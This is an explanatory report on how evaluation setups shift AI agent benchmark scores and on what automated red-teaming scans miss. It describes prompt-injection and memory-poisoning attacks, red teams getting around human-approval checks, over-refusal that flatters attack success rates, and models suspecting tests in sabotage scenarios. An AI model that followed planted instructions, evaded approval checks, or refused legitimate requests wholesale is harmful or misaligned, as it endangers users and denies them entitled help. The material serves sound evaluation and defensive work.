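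Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes, but they were the main problem in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. At least 26 to 36 other passes must have come from tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a correct solution likely to fail. A model might have inferred the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered the original solution, and the score doesn't show which. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark, but a score of 80.3% is plausible for a strong model and would not have prompted an audit by itself.

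## How far does the test setup move a model's score?

A new scaffold and corrected grading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard from 42% to 95% in about a week, with no change to the model. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Time limits, memory and the rule for counting crashes can also change a score, though usually by less.

### CORE-Bench Hard, from 42% to 95%

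*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which an agent gets a scientific paper's code and data. At the Hard level, the agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as what accuracy a neural network had at a certain point in its training or what correlation a plot shows. This level has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

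*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) describes how the model's score changed. The leaderboard team first tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold it had built to compare models on equal terms. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and pointed out several grading errors. The team confirmed his result and regraded the affected answers by hand. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the percentages, and the task counts follow from them.

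| Setup for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, regraded by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

Some grading errors came from how the team set its reference answers. It had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the three results. If the results were identical, the range had no width, so the harness rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The number of passes rose by only seven, so one of the nine had presumably counted as a pass already.

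The new scaffold added 35.6 points and the corrections added 17.7, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the scaffold. This split is uncertain because the leaderboard lists a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, and some of CORE-Agent's 26 failures may also have been grading errors. If corrections had also added seven passes to CORE-Agent's run, it would have scored 59%, and the gap between the scaffolds would still be about 36 points, compared with 52 points if they had added none.

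With Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. That fall was only four tasks in a single run, so it may be chance. Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but trailed it by 36 points in Claude Code. The team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

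### What was wrong with the original tasks

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later searched the agents' logs more thoroughly and found 15 task errors, including wrong reference answers, malformed questions and tasks that no agent could solve. They also found 20 tasks in which an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file supplied with the code instead of running anything. The December corrections dealt with answers that had been wrongly marked as failures, so the 95% may include some passes from shortcuts.

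Most of these problems were hard to see when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, because few agents got far enough to expose a bad reference answer. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models on it in several scaffolds.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
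| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5's scores with CORE-Agent and Claude Code differ by only about 8 points, or three tasks, which could easily be chance. The original 36-point gap therefore seems to have depended heavily on the particular tasks, although the scaffold settings may also have changed between the two studies.

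GPT-5.4's 44-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, and both runs used the same reasoning setting. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. Across the models, reading answers from images worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code.

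A fault in the setup can also affect models differently. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also ran into broken links on this task, but repaired them and got the right answer. The harness recorded one failure and one pass, which reflected the models' resourcefulness rather than what the task was supposed to test.

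A model can get the same score in two setups while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across all scaffolds combined, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved all 39 tasks, but neither did so in any single scaffold.

### One model, 70% or 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on November 17, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

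ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its analysis of an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize calls both setups harnesses, but they differ in how they manage the model's memory, which is usually the scaffold's job.

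GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. The amount of reasoning also mattered much less with the adapter. Across six settings, from no reasoning to the maximum, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and never below 96.7% with the adapter. More computing power does not explain the gain, because the best adapter run cost less than the best standard run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. A model that loses its reasoning after each move probably has to redo much of it.

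Other developers' models also score higher with an adapter, but by different amounts. The adapter score given here for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results. It is presumably from an adapter run, because it is far above the standard score that Faisal reports.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

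GPT-6.2 Astra is first with an adapter, and Fable 5.2 is first without one.

Mixing the two setups can also exaggerate progress over time. ARC Prize's results show GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent rise of 92 points, but the July score came from the standard setup and the September score from the adapter. GPT-6 scored 62.7% in the standard setup, a rise of 55 points.

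### Memory, time and output length

An agent's commands usually run in a container, an isolated environment with a limited share of a computer's memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds the limit, the system may shut the container down mid-task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how these limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource levels, using the same model, harness and tasks each time.

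With the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons. Tripling the limit cut this to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on track to solve the task. With no limit, technical failures fell to 0.5% and the score rose by almost 4 more points, putting it 6 points above the score under the strict limit. Agents now also had enough memory for approaches that would otherwise have been impossible, such as installing a large collection of statistics software instead of writing the mathematics from scratch.

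The effect of the test setup depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the resource settings match.

Chance alone can move a model's score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. A 6-point effect of memory is therefore easy to miss without repeated runs, but GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between scaffolds is well outside that range.

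Time limits can turn a correct answer into a failure. In one CORE-Bench v1.1 task, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code diagnosed an obscure bug and computed the correct answer, but the 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected the answer. Five of Claude Code's seven failures in that study were timeouts. If more time had turned all five into passes, the average score of the two Claude models in Claude Code would have risen from 91% to 97%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because in three of the five cases the agent was stuck in a series of failed repairs.

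A limit on output length can also lower a reasoning model's score, because the model's working usually counts towards the limit and the model can run out of space before it states an answer. LayerLens' *The Setup Shapes the Score* cites a study in which changing only this limit moved accuracy by 70 points. LayerLens sells evaluation software and does not name the study, so the figure is weak evidence of the typical effect. It is plausible as an extreme case, since a short enough limit would reduce any reasoning model's score to zero.

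*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a more generous limit of 2 million tokens of new input and output per problem, plus another 20 million of repeated input that the system has stored. It reports that models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and reran key models, whose scores rose "significantly". Because it changed all three at once, the rerun doesn't show how much each contributed.

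Benchmark developers have begun to deal with the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for each task, and it has fewer timeouts than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit.

### How the harness collects the answer

A harness also has to extract the answer from the agent's output. If the instructions ask for a line beginning with "Answer:", the harness may search only for that line. A model that writes "The result is 42" then fails, even if 42 is correct. A looser rule would accept that answer, but it might also pick up the wrong number from a long explanation.

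Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench v1.1, of which one was a format mismatch and two were rounding or precision problems. These three failures came from a total of 390 runs, so fixing them would have raised the average score by less than one point. On the original benchmark, overly strict matching and vague questions together accounted for most of the 17.7 points that Opus 4.5 gained from regrading. Extraction rules may therefore lower scores much more on a neglected benchmark than on a well-maintained one.

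For a coding task, the answer is a set of changed files, and the harness has to collect them from the right folder, a step that failed with OpenHands on SWE-bench. The score can also depend on when the harness collects the files. When a model exceeds Epoch AI's token limit, the harness submits the files as they stand, so a finished repair can still pass. Opus 4.6's late answer on CORE-Bench might have counted if the benchmark had saved provisional answers in the same way.

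Epoch AI also tells models not to edit the tests, because the harness grades their work with the project's original tests. A model that renamed a function and updated the tests to match could fail even if its code was good. This one-sentence instruction makes such failures less likely, so two harnesses with the same tests but different prompts may produce different scores.

### Missing answers, refusals and crashes

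When a task has no verdict, the harness can count it as a failure or exclude it from the calculation. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out how Inspect, the institute's open-source harness, handles each case. Its main principle is to count the target's own failures against it, but not failures of the measuring equipment.

| What happened | What Inspect records | Does it count in the score? |
|---|---|---|
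| Wrong answer, or an answer in the wrong format | Incorrect | Yes, as 0 |
| Empty response or detected refusal | Incorrect or no answer | Yes, as 0 |
| The judge's verdict is unreadable | Unscored | No |
| The scoring software crashes | Error | No |
| The run crashes while the agent is working | Error | No, unless the user chooses to grade the unfinished work |

By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error. It leaves crashed tasks out of a score only if the user has told it to continue after errors. Users can also have it retry crashed tasks automatically.

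Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 63, fails 27 and crashes on 10. If the harness counts the crashes as failures, the score is 63%. If it drops them, the score is 63 out of 90, or 70%. Another agent that passes 66 of the 100 tasks without crashing would rank higher only if crashes count as failures.

The better rule depends on how the agent would have done on the ten tasks that crashed. If the crashes were random, it would probably have passed about seven of them, so 70% is the better estimate. But crashes are often more common on hard tasks. In Anthropic's experiment, the model would have failed most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits anyway. If our agent would have passed only one of the ten, its true score is 64%, and dropping the crashes overstates it by 6 points.

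Rerunning the crashed tasks is better than either rule when the cause was a network fault or a broken container. Rerunning helps less when the agent caused the crash, for instance by loading a file too large for the available memory. A customer with the same computer would have had the same problem, so that crash should arguably count as a failure.

Counting a crash as 0 makes a coding agent look less capable, but it makes a chatbot look safer in red-teaming, where a score of 1 means that an attack worked. A refusal correctly gets 0 in both kinds of test, because the coding agent has not done its job and the attack on the chatbot has failed.

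Dropping unreadable verdicts can also bias an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and the judge refuses to grade ten of the successful ones because the responses are so harmful. If it grades the other 90 correctly, the harness reports 10 successes out of 90, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Inspect does not automatically retry the judge after an unreadable verdict, so someone has to check how many responses were left unscored.

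The count of unscored tasks can be too low when a harness runs each task several times. If the first attempt at a task is correct and the judge returns no verdict on the second, Inspect's default average gives the task full marks and no longer counts it as unscored. The original record of the second attempt still shows the missing verdict.

Other harnesses follow other rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks unfinished tasks as incorrect. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out matters little for a typical model, since it would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another SWE-bench leaderboard by only 0.1 points. It could add at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all of the other 484 problems and none of these 16.

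### A standard setup or a tailored one?

ARC Prize argues that its standard setup makes scores comparable across developers because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a truly general AI should solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. A developer's adapter does some of that work for the model.

OpenAI argued the opposite in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The two settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed old material, as the provider adapter now does. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores for fairness.

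OpenAI's argument is sound, although the company had an obvious interest in the higher number. Developers who build on its models can turn on the same settings, so a test without them may be a poor guide to the products customers will use. Even a standard setup can favor some models over others. CORE-Agent gave every model the same interface, but Opus 4.6 solved every v1.1 task with it and GPT-5.4 solved only half. A company that compared the two models only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was poor at reproducing research, although it scored 95% in Codex CLI.

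When setups are tailored, each developer can keep adjusting its scaffold until the benchmark score rises, and some of those adjustments may help only on that benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues tested for this by running Codex CLI on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The scores stayed high, between 84% and 100%, which suggests that the scaffold was not tuned only to the original fields. A tailored comparison still can't show whether a better score came from the model or from the engineering around it.

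Since September 2026, ARC Prize has committed to reporting both kinds of score, clearly labeled, which is better than reporting only one. For a company choosing a model for its own scaffold, neither score is a good substitute for testing the model in that scaffold. A team that wants to rule out a dangerous ability has more reason to rely on the tailored setup, because an attacker can use whichever scaffold works best.

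## What can an automated scan not detect?

An automated scan can give a working product the same perfect score as a program that can only refuse. In the Microsoft training exercise mentioned earlier, the scan sends the 20 attack prompts first to a dummy target, a few lines of code that answer every message with the same refusal, and then to a real model. Microsoft tells developers to expect a clean result both times, and says the later scans give them a baseline for the model.

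### What 20 failed attacks rule out

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the grader makes no mistakes. The chance that all 20 attacks fail is $(1-p)^{20}$. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean scan, set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

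If the true rate were above 14%, fewer than 5% of 20-prompt scans would come back clean, so the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 14%. It may be far lower, or even zero, but 20 prompts are too few to show this.

For a scan of $N$ attacks, the bound is about $3/N$ when $p$ is small. Taking logarithms gives $N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. For 20 attacks, this approximation gives 15%, which is close enough for most purposes.

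A grader that misses real successes weakens the result. If it misses 30% of them, each attack has a $0.7p$ chance of being recorded as a success. The 13.9% limit then applies to $0.7p$, so $p$ itself could be as high as 13.9% ÷ 0.7, or about 20%. A 30% miss rate is plausible, since FAR.AI's judge missed 24% of successful attacks when checked against human labels.

| Attacks, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Shortcut, $3/N$ | If the grader misses 30% |
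|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The row for five attacks matters because the exercise has only five prompts in each of its four categories. If all five self-harm prompts fail, the true success rate for self-harm attacks could still be 45%. Even after 300 failed attacks, the rate could still be 1%, and at that rate 100 attacks a month would succeed against a popular product that faced 10,000.

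The table also overstates how much a scan shows when the scan disguises the same few seed prompts in many ways. Twenty seeds in 15 disguises make 300 attacks, but a target that refuses a seed in one cipher will probably refuse it in another, so the 300 results contain much less information than results from 300 unrelated attacks would.

### Why seed prompts are not random draws

The bound holds only if the prompts are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and nobody has a list of those attacks to sample from. Microsoft supplies a curated set of seed prompts, which includes only what its curators thought of, and describes the service as a way to find "known risks at scale". Model developers can also train their models to refuse well-known prompts, so a model may pass the scan and still fail against an attacker who searches for a prompt that works.

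*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. It used AgentDojo, the benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. The fixed attack was a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack used a language model that wrote a planted instruction, received the target's response and a score from another model, and tried again, up to 800 times. These are the results for four models without any added defence:

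| Target | Fixed template | Adaptive search | Median tries before a successful search worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The search succeeded in 75% of its 80 scenarios. If the template ran on the same 80, its zero successes against GPT-5 Mini would give an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. That bound is correct, but it applies only to that one template.

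The comparison is uneven because the search had up to 800 tries, and repetition alone raises the success rate. Some of the gap would probably disappear if the template also got hundreds of tries. Still, an attacker can also retry, and half of the successful searches against GPT-5 Mini needed no more than 58 tries.

Fixed prompts can also make a defence look better than it is. Adding a filter called PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the fixed template's success rate from 30% to 0%, but cut the search's only from 100% to 71%. A company that added the filter and reran a fixed scan would conclude it had solved the problem.

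The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) separated the effect of a benchmark's prompts from that of its grader. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks across setups, but the rankings of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose, were unstable. Companies that fine-tune a model for their own product should therefore be especially careful about relying on a single set of prompts.

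### What Foundry's scans leave out

Microsoft lists five limitations of its scans, in documentation for the older Foundry portal. Most of them concern agents.

The sensitive data in a scan is synthetic, and Microsoft warns that it does not represent real data. An invented customer record is usually short and tidy, whereas real sensitive data might be a colleague's passing mention of someone's illness in a 40-page email thread. An agent that protects the invented record may still disclose the illness when it summarises the thread, and the scan would not detect this because it includes no such thread.

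The mock tools only return this data and do not imitate how real tools behave. A real payment system can time out after it has taken the money, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. A real booking system changes after each action, so the agent's second step depends on its first. These mock tools cannot reveal such mistakes, however the agent responds to the attack.

Microsoft also has no fully locked-down sandbox, meaning an environment where the agent's actions can't reach real systems. It therefore restrains its attacks to avoid real damage. As a result, the scan tests the most destructive actions least realistically. Testing whether an agent would wipe a database, for example, is hard without one it can safely wipe.

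All the simulated users are attackers, so the scan can't measure how often the product harms or turns away people who ask innocent questions. An attack success rate (ASR) of 3% also doesn't mean that 3% of conversations go wrong, because attacks may be a tiny share of a product's conversations.

The last limitation listed is that the graders' verdicts vary and can include false positives. The list omits false negatives, which are successful attacks that the grader does not flag. These are more worrying when a scan is clean, because a team that reviews only flagged responses would have nothing to read and would never find them.

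### What PyRIT cannot observe

Security teams can avoid some of these restrictions by using PyRIT directly, but they then face others. PyRIT sends messages and grades the text it gets back. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, assessed the toolkit in June 2026 with OWASP AI Exchange, a security project. The alliance's report, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), concludes that PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or tool execution.

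A tester might tell a bank's agent that it now has an administrator's role and ask it to open a restricted file. If the agent replies "Done", PyRIT's grader will probably count the attack as a success, even if the bank's access controls blocked the request. If the agent opens the file and then writes that it can't help, the grader will probably count the attack as a failure. Only the bank's logs show what happened. PyRIT can make both errors because it treats roles, permissions and memories as part of the conversation, while in a real product other software enforces them.

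The assessment rates PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming, 80% for testing how an agent responds to hostile prompts, and 40% for checking what the whole system does. These look more like expert ratings than measurements, but their order is plausible. PyRIT has no built-in way to test several agents working together or to detect an agent's behaviour drifting over a long task.

A team could fix much of this by connecting PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the agent's logs, but the Cloud Security Alliance warns that doing so takes considerable engineering and expertise. Foundry's agent tests partly address the problem because they grade the output of tools as well as the agent's text, but they use the mock tools described above.

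### What a year of human testing found

Microsoft has a team that attacks AI products by hand. Its June 2026 report, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, covers twelve months of tests against deployed agents. The report adds seven kinds of failure to the team's April 2025 list. The team had based that list largely on interviews and predictions, and some of the predictions turned out to be wrong.

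The testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Many agents have to ask a person before they do something risky, and the testers got around this requirement at what the report calls very high frequency. In several tests, an attack that began with outside content led to serious results, such as stolen data, without requiring any human action after the agent was started. The testers also often succeeded with planted instructions and with false entries in an agent's long-term memory. One successful injection could affect many later sessions.

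These failures are hard for a scan to find because they develop over several steps. The testers sometimes introduced misleading material early in a session and benefited from it much later. No single message was clearly suspicious, so a grader that reads one exchange at a time would have nothing to flag. Foundry's documented tests for leaks and prohibited actions cover only a single exchange. Microsoft says testing the model alone will not reveal several of these failures, and testers need to follow complete tasks through the whole system.

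The report describes frequencies only in words and omits how many agents the team tested and how many resisted. Red teams also tend to work on products that someone already considers risky. The team did not run a scan on the same agents for comparison, so the findings show that people can find these failures in real products, but not what share of them a scan would have missed.

### People and automated search on the same targets

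*The Attacker Moves Second* comes closer to a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. It ran an automated search and also held a contest, with $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote planted instructions to attack AgentDojo's agents. The contestants and the search attacked the same combinations of task, model and defence in 29 scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which an attack worked |
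|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 tries per scenario | 69% |

In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded, but the automated search failed in about nine. This is strong evidence that a target can be vulnerable even when an adaptive automated attack fails. A typical company scan with fixed prompts would presumably have done worse.

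This comparison is weaker evidence that people are better attackers. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, whereas the search had a single run. According to the study, the search's results varied a lot from run to run, and several independent runs would probably do much better. The search did well against individuals. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best beat it by only about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than it. Even the individual comparison is rough, because people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

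Success rates from human testers can be misleading too. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% worked with a filter called PromptGuard. This is probably because different people took part in the two versions, or because someone who found a working attack kept submitting variations of it, rather than because the filter helped the attackers. Against GPT-5 Mini with the same filter, only 1.3% of submissions worked, although contestants eventually beat every challenge in the contest.

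Both kinds of attacker needed human judgment at some point. AgentDojo's automatic check was sometimes wrong during the contest, and human judges ruled on appeals. In a separate experiment, an attacking model trained on a score learned to raise it by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are harder to attack. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that in 2024 a clever contestant could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and that developers have since made them substantially more robust. Setting up attacks on agents also takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Although Gray Swan sells testing services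 and runs such contests, this is a plausible explanation of why human testing is getting more expensive.

### What automation does better

Human testers are slow and inconsistent. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* notes that they may overlook some kinds of attack altogether. Software can try all 24 of Foundry's attack strategies on each of several hundred seed prompts overnight, which few people would have the patience to do. PyRIT can send thousands of prompts in parallel, and it records every exchange for others to examine.

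The garak scan by Erez and colleagues cost about $15 before they added a judge. The AgentDojo contest offered an average of $500 in prizes for each of its 40 challenges, on top of the cost of running the contest. The two exercises produced different things, but a company can afford a $15 scan every time it changes a product, which is more often than it could hold a contest.

Frequent scans are most useful for regression testing, or checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A fixed list of prompts works well for this, even if it represents real attacks poorly. If a chatbot resisted all 500 attacks on a list last month but gives in to 12 of them after an update, something has probably got worse, provided the grader hasn't changed. Cloud Security Alliance considers PyRIT well suited to regression testing because a team can run it automatically whenever the software changes.

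Automation is weaker at discovering new kinds of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as still critical for this. The automated search on AgentDojo is consistent with their view: it broke most of its targets but produced no obviously new strategy. When a human tester discovers an attack, though, the tester can add it to the scan's list, so that the scan checks every later version of the product against it.

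### When a low score comes from refusing too much

The dummy target in Microsoft's exercise has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% because it refuses everything. Real products can also lower their ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, and a scan that sends only attacks will record this as an improvement.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 100 are malicious. Chatbot A complies with 2% of the malicious requests but also refuses 30% of the legitimate ones. Chatbot B complies with 5% and refuses 2%. A scan that sends only similar attacks makes A look more than twice as safe. But A answers two malicious requests and refuses 2,970 legitimate ones, while B answers five and refuses 198. A may be the right choice when the requests concern bomb recipes, but it almost certainly isn't when they concern resetting a password.

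AgentDojo measures how much a defense impairs an agent by recording how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. The PIGuard filter stopped every attack that used the fixed template, but it also cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The problem is acute in computer security, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A company might scan its own network for weaknesses in order to fix them, while an attacker runs the same scan to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models Anthropic compared, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards that protect the released product. Such safeguards can also block harmless uses, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says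 that model's filters will continue to block some while the company works to reduce their errors.

Scale AI, which sells testing services and data to AI developers, published a grading method in November 2026 that tries to separate caution from indiscriminate refusal. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, score each conversation twice. One score describes the user's request, and graders assign it before they see the model's response so that the response doesn't make an innocent request look malicious or a malicious one look innocent.

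The other score describes how far the response moved the user towards causing harm. Graders consider what the user would still have to do. A user who receives a finished program only has to find a victim, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the program. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so they treat three harmless-looking fragments that combine into a working tool the same way as the complete tool.

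The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model supplies a working scanner, the finding is of medium severity. If the user has named a target, supplying the same scanner is a critical finding. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To detect such refusals, the testers write four versions of a prompt on one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. The dummy target would fail this test because it is equally cautious about all four.

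The method clearly improves on ASR alone, although it needs more work from graders, who may disagree about what a user intended. Oathout and colleagues also report a simpler result from September, the share of 1,849 misuse prompts on which a language-model judge found a violation by each of six models. The rate was 44% for the worst model, whose weights anyone can download. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. The judge therefore raised very few false alarms on those two models, but the rate doesn't show how many violations it missed, or how many defenders the models would have refused to help.

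### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 96% of runs in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in that share of runs. The figure also doesn't carry over to a company's scan, which mostly checks whether a model will follow a harmful request from someone else. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Suspicion is a serious problem there because the test is supposed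 to show what a model does of its own accord when it thinks the situation is real.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could still affect a scan if it makes the model refuse more. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied four open models on sets of harmful requests. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the set. Fixing the activity of 5,000 of each model's internal units nearly eliminated these remarks. Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, the model the researchers examined most closely.

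The remarks themselves explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, so the result does not prove that suspicion causes refusal. About half of the fall arose because the same units also contribute directly to refusal, so switching them off weakens refusal whether or not the model suspects anything. Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which voiced suspicion had little effect on open models' behaviour, and another in which it raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5.

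It is unclear how much evaluation awareness affects Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one of its audits, but argues that Anthropic barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

A company's scan gives a model plenty of clues that it is being tested, such as blunt requests to loot a bank and databases full of invented customers. If those clues make the model more careful than it is with real users, the measured attack success rate (ASR) will be too low, and sending more prompts of the same kind won't correct it.

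## How can a team check its graders and correct its scores?

To find out how often its grader is wrong, a team first writes down what counts as a success, then has people label a sample of the responses it collected. It uses those labels to measure the grader's error rates for each target and type of attack, and then corrects the score or replaces the grader. The team cannot use this method to correct a score for attacks it never sent, or for a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test.

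### The criterion and the sample

A team needs a criterion first, because without one nobody can say whether a grader is right. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion, which an expert would apply, from the grader, which approximates it. They also warn that a precise criterion can be a bad one. For example, a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus" is clear but has nothing to do with safety. A useful criterion names the harm the company cares about and settles the predictable hard cases, such as whether instructions that would not work still count.

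The team then chooses a sample of responses for people to label. Suppose a scan of one target produces 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, and the grader has the error rates used earlier, a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. It flags 180 of the harmful responses and 490 of the harmless ones, or 670 in all. If people label only flagged responses, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they can find the false positives but not the 20 harmful responses the grader missed. A random sample of 1,000 responses would include both kinds of error, but it would contain only about 20 harmful responses, of which the grader would have missed about two.

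The team can get more from the same 1,000 labels by sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately, for example 400 flagged and 600 unflagged. People would find about 107 harmful responses among the flagged ones and one or two among the unflagged ones. The team then has to weight the labels, because each unflagged label represents about 16 responses and each flagged label fewer than two. Without the weights, it would calculate a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 33%.

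Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's error rates separately for each combination of target and attack method, since they can differ. This is sound advice, but a team with three targets and four attack methods would need 12 samples.

### When the labellers disagree

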